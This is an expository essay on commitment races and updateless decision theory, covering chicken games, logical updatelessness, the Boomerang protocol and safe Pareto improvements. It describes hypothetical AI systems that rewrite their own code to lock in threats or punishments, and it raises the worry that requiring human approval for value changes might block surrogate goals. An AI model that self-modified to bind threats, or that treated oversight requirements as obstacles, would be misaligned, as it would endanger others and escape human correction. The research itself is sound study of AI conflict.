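Parfit's other example shows a difference between Gauthier's theory and UDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees this and realises that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. According to Parfit, Gauthier has to call this rational, because it results from a useful disposition. UDT recommends taking the drug but gives no reason to burn the manuscripts, because burning them doesn't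 deter the robber.

The woman on the island could escape only because the man had neglected to threaten her over becoming a threat-ignorer. He could have committed in advance to blowing up the island if she became one. If she had then changed without hearing about that commitment, both would have died before he had asked for any coconuts.

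## Two agents who commit before they know enough

The couple on the island would have died because each committed without knowing what the other had done. Sometimes an agent has a reason to commit while still ignorant. In *The Commitment Races problem*, online by August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo describes how this leads to trouble.

Kokotajlo is concerned with agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice created the options they now face. He calls such agents cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. He also calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. When two of them meet, the one who learns of the other's commitment adjusts to it. Each therefore gains by committing before learning about the other,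 which leads to a commitment race.

Both agents would do better if they learned about the world and each other before committing. Kokotajlo compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the stakes grow. The players gain together by continuing, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

### What it means to commit first

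"First" here refers to how much an agent has learned about the other by the point in her reasoning at which she commits, not to clock time. Suppose Ann decides on Monday, without considering Ben, that she will never swerve. The previous Friday, Ben correctly predicted her decision and chose to swerve. Ben decided three days earlier, but Ann committed first because only Ben's choice took the other's into account.

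This can put an agent at a disadvantage for thinking. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless agents with limited computing power, points out that an agent can learn about her opponent's strategy without watching him, just by guessing what he will do or working out some elementary game theory about his incentives. If he foresees that she will do this and adapt to what she finds, he has a reason to hold firm. She may therefore want to commit before she thinks any further.

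One of Soto's readers asked how two updateless agents could race to commit, since each is only discovering a decision that its program had already settled. Soto replied that while an agent is still reasoning, it is uncertain about both its own decision and the other's. It may then believe that holding firm would make the other agent more likely to yield. If it thought the two choices were independent, it would have no reason to hurry.

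### Two confident drivers

Take the game of chicken from earlier, in which a crash costs each driver 100, a lone swerver loses 1 and the other driver gains 5. If a driver thinks the other will yield with probability *q*, holding firm is better than swerving when

$$5q-100(1-q)>-(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\tfrac{99}{104}\approx 95.2\%$$

Suppose two drivers are each 96 per cent sure that the other will yield. Each expects to gain 0.80 by holding firm and to lose 0.04 by swerving, so both commit to holding firm and each loses 100. Like the Baron and the Countess, the drivers acted correctly on their priors. If they are updateless, seeing the other car still coming doesn't change what they do, because they chose their policies without regard to that observation.

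One might hope that they would think for longer before committing. But suppose each can either commit at once or study the other first, and that two drivers who both study will agree to toss a coin, which is worth 2 to each. The first driver's payoffs are:

| | The other commits at once | The other studies first |
|---|---|---|
| She commits at once | −100 | 5 |
| She studies first | −1 | 2 |

Deciding when to stop thinking is another game of chicken. An agent does better to commit at once if she is more than about 97.1 per cent sure that the other agent will study first.

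Crashes would be rare if the drivers had accurate beliefs about each other. If each committed immediately 2.9 per cent of the time, neither could gain by changing that rate, and both would commit immediately in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. The danger comes from badly wrong priors, and the earlier an agent commits, the less time she has had to correct hers.

Agents can also clash when neither wants to bully the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

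Suppose the possible deals between two systems lie on a straight line. At one end, the first system gets 6 and the second gets 10. At the other, the first gets 10 and the second gets nothing. The Nash solution is the deal worth 6 and 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system about 7.1. If the first system insists on 7.1 and the second regards any demand above 6 as bullying, they go to war when they meet, though each meant only to defend itself.

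Even a short delay in communication could lead two agents to commit to incompatible demands. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

Devastating threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that a machine could commit itself just by altering its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he couldn't really commit to anything. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks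 the stakes justify much more work on them.

### Ignoring one's own calculations

An updateless agent disregards what she observes when she chooses a policy, but she still has to calculate what each policy would lead to. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of choice assume an agent can carry out every relevant calculation. A real agent has to stop calculating at some point, and by then she may have concluded that the other side will hold firm. To keep that conclusion from weakening her position, she would have to be logically updateless, which means choosing her policy without regard to either her observations or the results of her calculations.

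Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. He asks for 100 dollars if the digit is even. If it is odd, he pays 10,000 dollars to anyone he predicts would have paid had it been even. An agent who doesn't know the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. If she is logically updateless, she still pays after working out that the digit is even, although she then knows that the other case was never possible.

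It is hard to say exactly what such an agent does. In a draft report from 2023, Soto compares the mugging that uses a coin with the one that uses a digit of pi. With a coin, the predictor can run the agent's program, tell it that the coin landed the other way, and see how it responds. Nothing else in the program contradicts the false report. With a digit of pi, the program may calculate the digit and detect the lie. The predictor would then have to tamper with that calculation, and Soto knows of no principled way to pick out the steps that count as calculating the digit.

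This adds to the problem with logical counterfactuals in Retro Blackmail, because part of the agent's reasoning now has to change while the rest stays the same.

The same difficulty came up in the comments on a 2026 LessWrong post by the person who proposed commitment theory. The post argues that FDT's defenders rely on metaphysical claims they rarely state, such as that an agent's choice could make her present reality impossible, or that she should care about what happens in other realities. Dai commented that ordinary updatelessness fits some of these views well, such as the view that all possible worlds are real. It is much less clear what view would fit logical updatelessness, since there is no possible world in which pi has different digits.

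The post's author suggested treating the result of a calculation as one more experience. Nobody can check a long calculation all at once, so an agent who seems to have found an even digit might be deluded, and the digit might be odd. Another participant objected that this describes an agent whose thinking has gone wrong, which is a poor guide to what she would do if she were thinking correctly. The author accepted that the technical problem remained but didn't see a philosophical one.

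Others denied that FDT needs any metaphysics and, like Yudkowsky and Soares, pointed out that a CDT agent also considers acts she won't perform. That seems a fair defence of refusing blackmail, but a programmer can't learn from it how to make an agent reason as if she had never calculated a digit.

Several people have tried to build logically updateless agents with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and refine those probabilities as they calculate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* presents an agent that ignores which logical theory it is in but still uses the results of particular computations. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a partial substitute, but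 it takes logical counterfactuals for granted, and they are another unsolved problem.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* makes the most practical of these proposals. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how she will use whatever she calculates later. This deals with several of the standard problems. However, her choice of policy depends on beliefs she formed after very little thought, the same beliefs that lead the two confident drivers to crash.

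### Soto's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In February 2024, Soto argued against a claim he had often heard, that superintelligent AI systems would avoid such conflicts because they would be updateless. An updateless agent does what is best by her prior, but updatelessness doesn't determine which prior she has. Two updateless agents who start with different beliefs can adopt policies that clash, and an agent who adopts a policy because of a bad prior keeps it even when evidence against it arrives.

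An agent who lets her action depend on some fact can respond well to that fact, but others may exploit the dependence. For example, if a driver always swerves for someone who has committed to driving straight, others can make her swerve by committing to it.

Soto argues that she would still be exploitable if she learned everything and then decided which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what she had learned, she would be updateless about those facts.

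He allows an exception when she knows in advance how a fact will be useful. If the only use for the trillionth digit of pi were to answer a question on a quiz show, she could commit to using it there and ignoring it everywhere else. But she will rarely know every situation in which a fact might help or harm her.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents who are afraid to learn. He argued that an updateless agent responds to new information as her past self would have wanted, so information can't harm her by setting her against that past self, and she never needs to stay ignorant. The only exception he allowed was if another agent punished her specifically for having learned something, and that agent would lose by doing so.

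Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted that he had caricatured them in a couple of places for lay readers, but said his argument didn't depend on the caricature. An updateless agent still has to decide in advance whether her actions will depend on a given fact, and no rule gives the right answer regardless of her beliefs. Agents with different priors will make different decisions. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on priors, or ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate.

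Yudkowsky's point holds for an agent who has already settled on the best policy by her prior. She can then learn anything safely, because the policy specifies how to respond to it. But an agent with limited time has to find that policy by thinking, and the race gives her a reason to stop early. The point also doesn't help the two drivers who were 96 per cent sure of each other. They crashed because their policies were to ignore what they learned, not because they avoided learning it.

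Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Being smarter makes a fixed task easier, such as beating a human at Go, but doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself. More intelligent agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to get a larger share. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and bargain without falling into commitment races.

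### Updating on some facts only

There are many policies between updating on everything and updating on nothing. One reader suggested that an agent should update on the results of her calculations but not on her observations. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still refuse ordinary blackmail. She would do badly in a mugging based on a digit of pi, but the reader was willing to accept this because such cases seem rare.

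Soto had two objections. Philosophers since Quine have doubted that a sharp line separates facts we calculate from facts we observe. More seriously, an agent who responds to what she calculates can still lose out to one who doesn't. Soto would give up that advantage if everyone else did, but he didn't think they were very likely to.

Kokotajlo suggested in a later discussion that an agent could keep thinking about most subjects while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents might do. She would first study bargaining in general and look for good ways to handle commitments. This seems sensible, since much of what she learned about mathematics or physics would give an opponent no leverage over her. But she would learn something about how opponents are likely to behave even from general game theory, so she would have to judge in advance which subjects were safe.

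*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023) proposes a remedy for agents who discover a possibility they had never considered. In its version of chicken, Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she yields, and nothing if the other driver yields. The other driver predicts her policy, and she assumes he will respond to it sensibly, so she plans to hold firm whatever he does. When he holds firm anyway, it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never yield.

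If Alice is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given such drivers at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that revised prior. If the revised probability is one half, she loses 5 on average with a policy of holding firm and 1 with a policy of yielding to drivers who hold firm, so she yields. She would keep holding firm only if the probability were below one tenth.

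But an ordinary driver can exploit her open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will yield once she has thought of drivers who never do, he can hold firm to give her the idea. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always avoid such exploitation and be the best by the revised prior. They prefer a policy that is best by the revised prior, and accept that an open-minded agent will sometimes be exploited.

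Open-minded updatelessness corrects a prior that left something out, but the two confident drivers had each considered that the other might hold firm and had given it too low a probability. Macé and colleagues say that agents should plausibly also revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors, but leave that for later work.

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, considers a related case in which a counterfactual mugger repeatedly demands payment over a single coin toss. A fully updateless agent would pay every time, as long as each payment was worthwhile by her prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited by Demski in May 2026) presents the approach as an attempt to get the benefits of both updating and not updating. Soto, who had discussed the idea with its developers, thought it helped identify safer kinds of partial commitment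 but didn't remove the underlying trade-off.

### Commitments with conditions

Another remedy is to commit conditionally. In chicken, each driver could commit to holding firm unless the other committed first. If both can verify who committed first, they don't crash. In more complicated bargaining, however, an agent would have to foresee every commitment that might conflict with hers.

Boomerang, a protocol from an AI safety training programme, gives agents time to notice such conflicts. Both parties register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then its owner can decide to withdraw it. The owner submits that decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read at the time but others can check later. Only the party whose commitment becomes binding later may make its decision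 depend on the other party's.

Suppose that one second after the start, Alice commits to holding firm. A second later Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same. The delay is one minute. Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves. In the protocol's example, she gains 10 and he loses 20, whereas each would have lost 100 in a crash.

A further rule lets them improve on this. Bob might offer to stop, declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gets 11 and he loses only 1.

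Even under the protocol, Bob could hold firm to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents might also make binding commitments elsewhere, or reveal their decisions early through a trusted intermediary. The protocol's designer thought the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the same authority.

The protocol also relies on clock time. It can show that Alice registered her commitment a second before Bob, but not which of them had already taken the other's likely behaviour into account. If an agent's code contained an unconditional commitment before she joined, the delay gives her no reason to withdraw it. So Boomerang looks useful for agents who rushed their commitments but are still willing to reconsider, and much less useful for agents who are updateless about each other's moves.

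### Making failed threats less harmful

The agents could instead accept that some commitments will clash and try to limit the damage. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to do this. They are changes in bargaining that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies. One kind is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something less harmful to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year.

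Suppose the Countess comes to dread the Baron burning 99 of his own money as much as she dreads the scandal. He can now threaten to burn the money instead. The new threat is just as likely to make her pay, and carrying it out would cost him 99 instead of 100, so he prefers it. His reasons for making a threat and for choosing the size of his demand hardly change. But if both have committed and the threat fails, the Countess keeps her reputation and loses nothing by the values she started with.

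In another kind, called renegotiation, each side submits a program that bargains as it would have anyway. If that would end in conflict, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and both accept it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni's agenda cites 2024 work in which he and his colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Their scheme leaves no agent worse off than if she had given in completely. In the game of chicken, the two confident drivers would each lose at most 1 instead of 100.

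As with the simulated crash, though, an agent might demand more because she expected the scheme to protect her. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might rule this out. The first is that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part in the scheme, and the second is that they don't depend on whether she expects the other side to take part. He doesn't yet know which condition agents would insist on, or how developers could make sure an AI system met it.

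It can also be hard to tell whether any such improvement is available. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies this question in three settings. It gives efficient methods for some cases but shows that others are NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

A commenter on the agenda thought none of this would be necessary, because intelligent agents who followed logical decision theories could give in to threats just rarely enough to make threatening unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied, as he had in objecting to the Fair Policy, that a threatener might already have committed while expecting a different policy. Safe Pareto improvements still reduce the harm in that case.

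DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how he would test current models for reasoning that could rule out such options. He had found that the models mostly reasoned poorly about the subject, even with a good deal of background material. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants at a workshop in February had stressed the need for such tests and for clearer concepts.

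DiGiovanni notes that a surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before she makes any other bargaining commitments. If she has already fixed her demands, an opponent may suspect that she set them high because she expected the surrogate goal to protect her. She may therefore have to decide on a surrogate goal early, while she still knows little about the agents she will bargain with.
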